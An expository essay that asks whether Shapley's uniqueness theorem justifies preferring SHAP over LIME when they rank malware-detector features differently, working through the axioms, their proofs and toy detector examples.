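# Whether the Shapley axioms can decide between SHAP and LIME when they disagree about a security classifier

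## SHAP, LIME and what it means for them to disagree

SHAP and LIME explain single decisions of a machine-learning classifier by giving each feature, or piece of information the classifier received, a number for how much it contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

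SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which a theorem shows is the only division rule that meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. LIME has no comparable theorem. Security researchers apply both methods to malware and intrusion detectors, and the two often rank the features of the same file differently. Whether the theorem can settle these disagreements in SHAP's favor depends on exactly what each method computes.

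### From a file to a score

A classifier for Windows malware usually works on a fixed-length row of numbers, called features, that separate software extracts from the program file. Many later researchers adopted the feature format published in *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018). A Windows executable starts with headers that describe the file, followed by sections, which are blocks of code or data. The EMBER features cover each section's name, size and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look (compressed or encrypted content scores high). They also cover the functions that the program imports from Windows libraries. There are too many possible function names to give each its own feature, so the extraction code hashes them into 1,024 slots, and a single feature can stand for several unrelated functions.

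Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, extended the format to 2,568 numbers per file, adding entries for digital signatures and parsing errors. They also trained a standard classifier on data in this format, an ensemble of decision trees that gives each file one score. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the benign files, it catches 94.48% of the malicious ones.

Network intrusion detectors are also security classifiers. Their input is typically a flow, a summary of one connection between two machines, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) applies SHAP and LIME to a neural network that classifies alerts from an intrusion detector.

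A bare score does little to help the person who has to act on it. According to *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), the volume of automated alerts reliably exceeds what analysts can review, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) adds that false alarms and time pressure wear down analysts' attention. An analyst can read ten numbers but not 2,568, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) treats inspecting the top ten features as the typical use of an explanation. According to *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026), the analyst may be triaging an alert, justifying a quarantine or auditing a detector before deployment. These jobs do not all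 call for the same kind of list, which will matter below.

### Dividing up a score: the Shapley value

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to one prediction. A contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline, which might be the classifier's score on a blank input or its average score over a collection of files. Lundberg and Lee's definition starts from the average score.

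To find out what entropy contributed, we would like to run the detector without it, but the detector accepts only complete rows of numbers, so somebody has to choose a value to put in its place. The terms for this come from game theory. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features that count as present while the others count as absent. The value function $v(S)$, also called the game, gives the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present. With every feature present, $v$ is the file's actual score, and with none present it is the baseline score.

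*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to fill the empty slots. The first inserts fixed reference values. The second, interventional SHAP, draws values from background data and ignores how they relate to the features that are present. The third, conditional SHAP, averages over the values that are likely given the present features. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same result when the features are independent, but the features of real files rarely are.

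Once someone has chosen $v$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $d$ is their number. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$: the change in the score when $i$ joins the features already there. The fraction looks forbidding, but it is only a count. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained his value by letting the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and crediting each with whatever the total rises by on arrival. The value is the average of that credit over all orders, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ have arrived before $i$. With three features, a given feature arrives first in a third of the orders and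 last in a third. In the remaining third it arrives second, half the time after one of the other two features and half the time after the other, so those two coalitions get a weight of one sixth each.

Shapley's paper includes a market for gloves that illustrates the averaging. One trader has a right glove, two traders have a left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the right glove adds a dollar unless he arrives first, so his value is two thirds of a dollar. An owner of a left glove adds a dollar only when he arrives second, immediately after the owner of the right glove. That happens in one order out of six, so each left-glove owner's value is a sixth of a dollar, and the three values add up to the dollar.

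Calculating Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for every coalition, and 2,568 features form $2^{2568}$ coalitions, a number with 774 digits. SHAP software therefore estimates the values or exploits the structure of particular models. KernelSHAP estimates them by weighted regression, which makes it more similar to LIME than the Shapley formula suggests.

### Fitting a line nearby: LIME

LIME instead relies on the idea that a classifier that is very complicated as a whole may still behave simply near a single input, where a simple model can approximate it.

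LIME begins by making perturbed copies of the input. For text, each copy is the original document with a random selection of its words removed. Security features are mostly numeric, and for these the standard software divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, that each hold about the same share of the training data. For every copy and every feature, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from that bin. It also records a 1 if the bin contains the original value, and a 0 if not. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this method in detail.

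Next, LIME runs the classifier on every copy and stores the scores. It needs no other access to the classifier, so it works on any model, even one whose internals are secret.

LIME then weights each copy by its closeness to the original. In the default version for tables, the weight is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features that changed bin and $\nu$ is a width the user can set. With a width of 1, a copy with one changed feature has a weight of 0.61 and a copy with three has 0.22. A small width confines the explanation to near neighbours, and a very large one makes every copy count almost equally.

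LIME now fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,\bigl(f(x_j)-g(z_j)\bigr)^2$$

where $x_j$ is a copy, $z_j$ its row of ones and zeros, $\pi_j$ its weight and $f$ the classifier. In the original version a cap on the number of features in the model keeps the result short enough to read.

The last step is to read off the coefficients. If the coefficient for entropy is 0.3, then in this neighbourhood a file whose entropy stays in the original's bin scores about 0.3 higher than one whose entropy does not, other things being equal. This describes the fitted linear model, which may fit the classifier badly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

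### A detector with three indicators

A small invented detector with three yes/no indicators makes it possible to compare the two methods by hand. The indicators are A for high entropy, B for an odd section name and C for a suspicious import. A file scores 0.6 if it has A, B or both, plus 0.2 if it has C. The file to be explained has all three indicators and scores 0.8. The baseline file has none and scores 0.

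The "or" between A and B is realistic. Packers compress an executable and unpack it when it runs. The packer UPX, for instance, puts the packed data into a section named UPX1, as Anderson and Roth note, and packed data have high entropy. More generally, Mohseni and colleagues point out that packing affects several groups of features at once, because they all come from the same file. A detector that has learned to react to packing may therefore need only one of these signs.

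| Coalition (indicators present) | Score $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.6 |
| A, C | 0.8 |
| B, C | 0.8 |
| A, B, C | 0.8 |

Here "absent" just means "no", so there is no dispute about what value to give an absent feature. C adds 0.2 to every coalition it joins. A adds 0.6 to any coalition without B and nothing to any coalition with B, and the same is true of B with respect to A. An attribution has to give A and B a single number each, even though the contribution of each is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes zero.

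### Three senses of "faithful"

When SHAP and LIME disagree, it is natural to ask which one is faithful. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model does, but people use the word for at least three different things.

It can mean that the attribution divides the score correctly. Lundberg and Lee require what they call local accuracy, which means that the baseline score and the attributions must add up to the actual score. For the example file, the three attributions must therefore add up to 0.8. This is a weak test on its own, since an attribution that gave the whole 0.8 to C would pass it. We need further standards to call one division correct and another incorrect, and the Shapley axioms are a proposal for what those standards should be.

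It can also mean that the attribution predicts the effect of small changes to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues call this local fidelity, and they require the explanation to match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". In the example file, removing A or B alone leaves the score at 0.8, while removing C alone lowers it to 0.6. Someone who cares about single changes should therefore rank C first and treat A and B as irrelevant. But removing A and B together lowers the score to 0.2, which can't be predicted from their separate effects. The attribution therefore depends on which changes count as small, and in LIME the kernel width determines that.

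Or it can mean that the attribution names features the model really uses. In the example, those are A, B and C. Suppose the example also has a fourth indicator, D, such as a very short import list, which is common in packed files but plays no part in the detector's rule. In this third sense, any credit given to D is an error. Mohseni and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP can give D credit merely because D tends to occur with a feature the detector uses. Interventional SHAP gives D zero. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's default version for tabular data does too, apart from sampling noise.

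These senses suit different purposes. An auditor who suspects that a detector relies on the wrong features needs the third, while an analyst asking what an attacker could change to evade the detector needs something closer to the second. None of them guarantees that the top features are related to malicious behavior. Warnecke and colleagues examined four security systems and found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions of every one. A faithful attribution for such a system ought to look odd to a malware expert, so the expert shouldn't reject it for that reason.

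Researchers often try to measure faithfulness with a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features and records how far the score falls. Warnecke and colleagues call theirs "descriptive accuracy". On the example detector, which ranking does better depends on how many features are removed. If one ranking runs A, B, C and another runs C, A, B, the second looks better after one deletion, because the score is 0.6 without C and 0.8 without A. The first looks better after two deletions, because the score is 0.2 without A and B and 0.6 without C and A.

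### Measuring the disagreement

The raw numbers from SHAP and LIME measure different things, since SHAP divides a score among the features and LIME reports the slopes of a fitted linear model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools, and 24 of them said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable. They compare the order of the features instead. Most regard the set of top features as the critical information, and they typically look at the first five to ten.

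The simplest measure follows that habit. Top-k overlap is the number of features that two explanations have in common among their first $k$, divided by $k$:

$$\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{k}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top features. A result of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have no feature in common. Krishna and colleagues rank features by the size of their numbers and ignore the sign, so two explanations can score 1 even if a feature is evidence for malware in one and against it in the other. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees also considered this kind of mismatch a disagreement, and it needs a separate check.

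Rank correlation compares whole orderings. The usual measure, Spearman's coefficient, is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is −0.5 for the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B. Their top-1 overlap is 0, their top-2 overlap is one half, and their top-3 overlap must be 1 because there are only three features. The two measures can differ widely on a real detector. If most of the 2,568 features have attributions near zero, their order is close to arbitrary and can lower the correlation even when the top ten match. Krishna and colleagues let the user choose which features enter the correlation, because practitioners said they look at the relative order of particular features. In their own experiments on tables and text, they computed it over all features.

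Some apparent disagreement is only noise. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same file can give different coefficients. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that cut numerical features into coarser steps and tracked how the explanations changed. At five or more steps, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did from one run to the next, although the very top of the ranking stayed the same. A difference in the middle of the list between one LIME run and one SHAP run may therefore be only noise. The obvious precaution is to run LIME several times and compute the overlap between those runs before comparing LIME with SHAP.

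Suppose an analyst has done that, and SHAP and LIME still rank different features first. Lundberg and Lee offer a reason to side with SHAP, which is that any method of this additive kind that does not yield Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or rise, the feature's attribution does not fall. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and that the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. The analyst still has to decide which feature to look at first. Can they use the axioms to choose between the two rankings?

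## What Shapley's uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley's theorem is about rules that take any game $v$ and return one number per feature. Some of the axioms compare what a rule returns for different games, so nobody can confirm that all the axioms hold by looking at one SHAP explanation of one file. The theorem proves that only one rule satisfies all the axioms. Whether this should persuade an analyst depends on whether there is any reason to accept them.

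### The four axioms

Game theorists define every game so that $v(\emptyset)=0$, which for a classifier means measuring $v(S)$ from the baseline score. The axioms below use $\phi_i(v)$ for the number that a rule gives feature $i$.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$ | The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ | Two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same number. |
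| Dummy | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$ | A feature that changes no coalition's score gets zero. |
| Additivity | $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ for all games $v$ and $w$ | If one game is the sum of two others, so are its attributions. |

Shapley's own list, in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), has one fewer axiom. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives it as symmetry, additivity (which the entry calls linearity) and a version of efficiency that also covers dummies. That version uses carriers, which are coalitions $T$ with $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$ for every $S$, so features outside $T$ make no difference. The axiom says that the members of a carrier share exactly $v(T)$. The set of all features is always a carrier, which gives ordinary efficiency. If some feature changes nothing, the set of all the others is also a carrier, with the same score.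 The shares in both sets must then add up to the same total, so the idle feature gets zero.

### The proof

The proof breaks a game into unanimity games, which are so simple that the axioms determine how each one's value is divided among the players. The unanimity game $u_T$ gives a coalition 1 if it contains every member of $T$, and 0 otherwise. For instance, $u_{AB}$ is a detector that scores 1 when indicators A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise.

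Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games:

$$v=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq N}c_T\,u_T,\qquad c_T=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subsetneq T}c_R$$

We can work out the weights from the smallest coalitions upwards. A single feature's weight is its score on its own. A pair's weight is the pair's score minus the weights of its two members. In general, $c_T$ is $v(T)$ minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside $T$. The sum reproduces $v$ because $u_T(S)$ is 1 exactly when $T$ lies inside $S$. The sum at any coalition $S$ is therefore the total weight of the coalitions inside $S$, including $S$ itself, and we chose $c_S$ to make that total equal $v(S)$.

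In the example detector, A and B each score 0.6 alone and C scores 0.2. A and B together also score 0.6, but their separate weights already come to 1.2, so the pair has a weight of −0.6. All the remaining weights are zero, which leaves

$$v=0.6\,(u_A+u_B-u_{AB})+0.2\,u_C$$

Now take one piece, $c\,u_T$. Every feature outside $T$ is a dummy and gets zero. Any two features inside $T$ make the same difference to every coalition that lacks both of them, namely none, so by symmetry they get the same number. By efficiency the numbers add up to $c$. Each member of $T$ therefore gets $c/|T|$, and we haven't used additivity yet. Its only job is to put the pieces back together:

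$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

A gets 0.6 from its own piece and half of the −0.6 from the piece it shares with B, which makes 0.3. B also gets 0.3 and C gets 0.2, so the three add up to 0.8.

This shows that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. To show that one does, we check the rule that averages each feature's credit over all arrival orders. In any one order, each feature's credit is the rise in the score when it arrives, so the credits add up to $v(N)$, and so do their averages. A dummy never raises the score, so it gets zero. Two interchangeable features get equal credit because swapping them in every order affects nothing else. If two score functions are added, each feature's credits add too. On the example detector, A gets 0.6 in the half of the orders in which it arrives before B and nothing in the other half, which again gives 0.3.

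Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that uniqueness follows from applying the axioms only to the subgames of $v$ and the games we can build from them by adding and subtracting. A subgame is the same detector with some features permanently switched off. For example, $-0.6\,u_{AB}$ is the detector with only A and B working, minus the detector with only A working, minus the detector with only B working. So the theorem doesn't depend on how the rule treats unrelated classifiers, but it still depends on how the rule treats differences between detectors, even though no one would deploy such a difference.

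### Dropping one axiom at a time

The uniqueness result needs all four axioms, because for each one there is a rule that breaks it and satisfies the other three. The example detector is too simple to separate all these rules, so we use a stricter one. It adds 0.6 only if A, B and C occur together, adds 0.18 for E, an invalid digital signature, and ignores D, the short import list. A file with all five indicators scores 0.78.

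| Rule | A | B | C | E | D | Total | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.78 | none |
| Equal split | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.78 | dummy |
| One fixed order | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.78 | symmetry |
| Banzhaf value | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.63 | efficiency |
| Banzhaf value, rescaled | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.78 | additivity |

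The equal split divides the total by the number of features, so D gets a share even though it contributes nothing. The fixed-order rule adds the features one at a time, in the order of the table's columns, and credits each with the resulting change. A, B and C have to occur together, and C is added last of the three, so it gets the whole 0.6 even though A and B have exactly the same role.

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, whereas the Shapley value puts equal weight on every order in which features can be added. A raises the score only if B and C are already present, which is true of a quarter of the coalitions it can join, so it gets a quarter of 0.6. The attributions sum to 0.63 and leave 0.15 of the score unassigned. The Banzhaf value is a serious alternative, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional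 Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists a published attribution method that uses it. It agrees with the Shapley value on the original example detector, because both rules split the joint effect of a pair in half, but the two differ once three or more features interact.

Multiplying the Banzhaf numbers by 0.78/0.63 makes them add up to the score but violates additivity. If we apply the rescaled rule separately to the two parts of the detector, A gets 0.2 from one and E gets 0.18 from the other. If we apply it to the whole detector, A gets 0.186 and E gets 0.223. The rescaling is also undefined for games in which the Banzhaf numbers add up to zero and the score is not zero.

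Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a rule without that gap. It gives dummies nothing and splits the total equally among all the other features. On the original detector, A, B and C would each get about 0.267, although C always adds exactly 0.2 to any coalition it joins. That looks wrong, but the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms all allow it.

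### Young's route: monotonicity instead of additivity

Additivity has drawn the most suspicion of the four axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Kumar and colleagues add that the sum of two games is not especially meaningful. A defender of the Shapley value would prefer not to rely on additivity.

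Young (1982), in the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces the additivity and dummy axioms with strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$, the player's value is also at least as large in $v$ as in $w$. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this property, a result he published in 1985.

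The proof starts by applying monotonicity in both directions. If a player makes the same marginal contributions in two games, its value can neither rise nor fall from one to the other, so it must be the same in both. In the game where every coalition scores zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A dummy in any other game makes the same marginal contributions as it would in the zero game, so it also gets zero. The dummy axiom therefore follows from monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency.

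The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity pieces in the game. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with fewer pieces. If some piece does not involve player $i$, we can delete it without changing any of $i$'s marginal contributions. Player $i$ gets its Shapley value in the smaller game, and so gets the same in the original game. This argument covers everyone except the players who belong to every piece. Those players are interchangeable, so they split the remaining payoff equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

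On the example detector, the argument first gives C a value of 0.2. C adds 0.2 to every coalition, as it does in the game $0.2\,u_C$, where it gets 0.2 because A and B are dummies. A and B are interchangeable in the detector, so they split the remaining 0.6 equally.

Young works with superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores. His induction is more roundabout because every game along the way has to stay superadditive. The example detector is not superadditive, since A and B score 0.6 each and 0.6 together. Redundant signs are common in malware, so a theorem limited to superadditive games would be of little use here. The simpler induction above covers all games.

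Young remarks that his proof only needs a player's value to depend on that player's own marginal contributions. He regards this condition as far weaker than additivity and the dummy axiom combined. I think it is the best argument for using the Shapley value as an explanation, because if two detectors respond to entropy in the same way whatever other features are present, it is hard to see why entropy should get a different value in each.

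### From games to models

Lundberg and Lee applied Young's version of the theorem to machine learning. They describe an explanation as a linear function of ones and zeros, where a 1 means that a feature is present. LIME's fitted model also has this form, so they can apply the theorem to both methods. Of their three conditions, local accuracy is another name for efficiency, and consistency is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models. The third, missingness, gives zero to any feature that is absent from the input being explained.

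Missingness, which is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, is only a bookkeeping condition that gives absent features zero attribution. A malware detector receives a number for every feature of every file, so no feature is absent and the condition doesn't rule out any attributions.

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 is that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. Young also assumed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee argue that consistency already implies it. They infer from the theorem that "methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy and/or consistency".

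That inference is false as printed. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. It is a rule that deletes the features one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting fall in the score. On the example detector, deleting A, then B, then C gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.2. These add up to 0.8, so the rule is locally accurate. It is also consistent, because each attribution is one of the feature's marginal contributions and can't fall if none of those contributions falls. But A and B get different numbers even though they are interchangeable, so the rule is not symmetric. Lundberg and Lee's argument for dropping symmetry includes a step that swaps two features, and van Batenburg points out that this swap is valid only if symmetry already holds.

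He also found a notational error in the printed formula, which pairs the weights for coalitions that exclude feature $i$ with the marginal contributions to coalitions that include it. In his example, two features that should share a score of 2 get 1/2 each. Shapley's own formula doesn't have this error.

Restoring symmetry is not quite enough, because some inputs have absent features. Suppose one feature is present and another is absent, and the model would respond to both in the same way. Missingness sets the absent feature's attribution to zero, symmetry then sets the present feature's attribution to zero too, and local accuracy fails. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to present features. He proves that the Shapley values are the only solution that satisfies these two restricted conditions together with local accuracy and missingness.

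His proof has further conditions that matter for malware. The way of filling in absent features must be fixed in advance, each coalition must correspond to one input, and different coalitions must correspond to different inputs. The proof needs these conditions because it turns games back into models by giving the input for coalition $S$ the score $v(S)$, which is impossible if two coalitions share an input but have different scores. Van Batenburg expects most ways of filling in features to meet these conditions, but many of the EMBER format's slots for imported functions will be empty both in the file and in a reference file. Switching such a slot "off" doesn't change the input, so different coalitions can share one. Versions of SHAP that average scores over many background files also break the conditions, because they use many inputs for each coalition. We can avoid both problems by stating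 the axioms for games directly, as Shapley did. Shapley's theorem then applies to whatever $v$ we have chosen.

The theorem does not determine which value function to use. Gevaert and Saeys note that methods can satisfy the same supposedly unique set of axioms and still contradict each other in practice. This can happen, for example, when the methods use different value functions.

A rule that fails an axiom does not necessarily give a bad answer on a particular file. The corrected theorem implies that any rule other than the Shapley value breaks one of the conditions for some model and input. LIME breaks efficiency because its coefficients need not add up to the score. But the Banzhaf value also breaks efficiency in general, and on the example detector it gives exactly the same numbers as the Shapley value.

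### Reasons for the axioms when nobody is paid

The Shapley axioms are easy to motivate when people are dividing money. Dubey (2024) shows that any game can be represented as an assignment of costly facilities to players, in which the equitable way to share the total cost is intuitively obvious, and the resulting shares are the Shapley value. This argument is attractive when the players will have to pay, but features such as high entropy or an odd section name can't be treated unfairly. Any reason to apply the axioms to them has to come from what the analyst wants to know.

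Lundberg and Lee offer some evidence from human judgment. They gave people short stories about simple models and asked them to assign credit for the outcome, on the assumption that a good explanation should match those of people who understand the model. The answers agreed with SHAP much more than with other methods. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for either a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both together. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to give each of them 1, and the answers aren't evidence for additivity or consistency. In the other story, three men jointly earned $1 for each question the best scorer among them got right. They had 5, 4 and 0 right answers, and the Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. Efficiency and the dummy axiom don't settle the split between the first two men, so this story does test something more, but because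 it is about dividing money, the answers may reflect people's views on fair pay rather than on what makes a good explanation.

The dummy axiom depends least on such stories. An analyst who asks what the detector responded to does not want to hear about a feature that makes no difference to it. But "no difference" means no difference to $v$, so whether a feature is a dummy can depend on how we fill in absent features.

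Symmetry is a sensible default for someone who knows only the game, since nothing in $v$ distinguishes the two features. But an analyst may also know that one feature causes the other, which is arguably a reason to credit the cause. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues that deliberately gives up symmetry by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They object that the results then depend on how much the analyst happens to know about the causes. Still, the proposal shows that one can have a respectable reason to reject symmetry. Symmetry is therefore an extra assumption that has to be argued for, and the mistake in Lundberg and Lee's proof is more than a technicality.

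Additivity has a natural interpretation when the model is itself a sum. Many malware detectors add up the outputs of many decision trees, and it is reasonable to want the explanation of the whole to be the sum of the explanations of the trees. This reason no longer applies if the software converts the sum into a probability, because the probability is not a sum of the trees' contributions. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what most people would expect. Their rule without additivity gives all the features that matter the same number. But in another of their examples, a model that multiplies independent features with an average of zero, the Shapley value also gives every feature the same share, however large or small the feature's value is.

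Consistency makes most sense for comparing two versions of a detector. If retraining makes the detector respond more strongly to entropy in every coalition, a fall in entropy's attribution would mislead an auditor. But with thousands of features, retraining will usually raise a feature's marginal contribution in some coalitions and lower it in others, and consistency then doesn't constrain how the feature's attribution changes. An analyst examining one alert from one detector isn't comparing versions, so this reason for wanting consistency doesn't apply.

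The remaining axiom is efficiency. It makes sense for dividing a payout, because a rule that leaves some of the money undistributed has failed at its task. Gevaert and Saeys say that attributions that don't sum to the total are unsuitable if the goal is to distribute the total. An analyst might have that goal, for instance when a report has to account for the whole score. But an analyst who reads only the order of the features has no use for a total, and the order can depend on whether efficiency is required. For the stricter detector, the Shapley value puts A, B and C ahead of E, the invalid signature, while the Banzhaf value, which satisfies every axiom except efficiency, puts E first. Rescaling the Banzhaf value restores efficiency and leaves E in first place, but the rescaled value violates additivity. To conclude from the axioms that entropy should come before the signature, the analyst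 has to accept both efficiency and additivity.

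## Mathematical comparison of LIME with the axioms

The disagreement between the Banzhaf and Shapley values matters in practice because a simplified form of LIME belongs to the same family as the Banzhaf value. This form satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency, and on the example detector it can rank the features differently from SHAP.

### One regression, two sets of weights

Lundberg and Lee showed in their Theorem 2 that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights are right. The regression chooses a starting value $\phi_0$ and one coefficient per feature to minimise

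$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

with no penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the Shapley values when $\pi$ is the Shapley kernel:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. These infinite weights force the fitted model to match the baseline score and the file's actual score exactly, so the attributions satisfy efficiency. KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions.

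LIME's weight is $\exp(-k/s)$, where $k$ is the number of features removed and $s$ sets the width. In the earlier notation for tabular data, $s=2\nu^2$. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default $\nu$ as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which makes $s$ one and a half times the number of features. For ten features, the weights per coalition are:

| Features removed | Shapley kernel | LIME, $s=1$ | LIME, default $s=15$ |
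|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0067 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.0003 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.55 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.00005 | 0.51 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a file with one feature left gets the same weight as a file with one feature missing. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original file, though very little at the default kernel width.

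The regression form does not favour SHAP. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) traces the Shapley version to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, and credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that the same regression with equal weights and no constraint gives the Banzhaf value. The paper's printed formula for the Shapley weights is upside down. The paper also proves that every rule that is linear in the game solves some least-squares problem. The proof is almost trivial, because finding the point closest to the rule's answer is already a least-squares problem. Any argument for one method over the other therefore has to be about the weights.

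### How the ranking reverses

The comparison is exact for an idealised LIME that scores all eight coalitions of the example detector instead of a random sample, uses no regularisation and, like SHAP here, treats an absent indicator as a "no". The two methods then share a value function and differ only in their weights.

SHAP's kernel gives each of the six intermediate coalitions a weight of 1/3. Among linear models that start at 0 and reach 0.8, the one closest to the six coalitions' scores has coefficients of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, which are the Shapley values we found before.

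For LIME, the weight $e^{-k/s}$ is a product with one factor per feature: 1 for a feature that stays and $e^{-1/s}$ for one that goes. Up to scale, these are the probabilities we would get by tossing a separate biased coin for each feature and keeping it with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/s}}$$

Because the coins are independent, the presence of A does not depend on the presence of B or C. A's regression coefficient is therefore the average score with A minus the average score without it. A adds 0.6 when B is absent, which happens with probability $1-p$, and nothing when B is present. So A gets $0.6(1-p)$, B gets the same, and C gets 0.2.

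| Width $s$ | $p$ | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.2 | 0.343 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.2 | 0.523 |
| 1.44 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.600 |
| 4.5 (default) | 0.555 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.734 |
| very large | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.2 | 0.800 |

At $s=1$, LIME ranks C first and SHAP ranks it last. LIME's order flips at $s=1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44. Below that width, LIME gives weight mostly to files that have lost few indicators, where B is usually still present to compensate for a missing A. SHAP gives equal weight to cases where B is present and cases where B has not yet been added.

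Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, prove the general result behind this calculation. When players join independently with fixed probabilities, the coefficients of the best linear approximation are weighted Banzhaf values, which are averages of each player's marginal contributions. They also show that the Shapley value is the average of these values over all common probabilities $p$ from 0 to 1. In the example, the average of $0.6(1-p)$ is 0.3. SHAP is thus a kind of average of idealised LIMEs, but it includes values of $p$ below one half, which this LIME cannot reach at any width and which give more weight to files that have lost most of their features.

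Widening the kernel brings LIME closer to SHAP for the detector with redundant indicators, but a narrow kernel works better for the stricter detector, which needs A, B and C together. For the stricter detector, LIME gives A $0.6p^2$, because both of its partners have to be present, and gives E, the invalid signature, 0.18. LIME agrees with SHAP that A, B and C come before E only when $s$ is below about 5.2. At the default for five features, 7.5, A gets 0.171 and E comes first.

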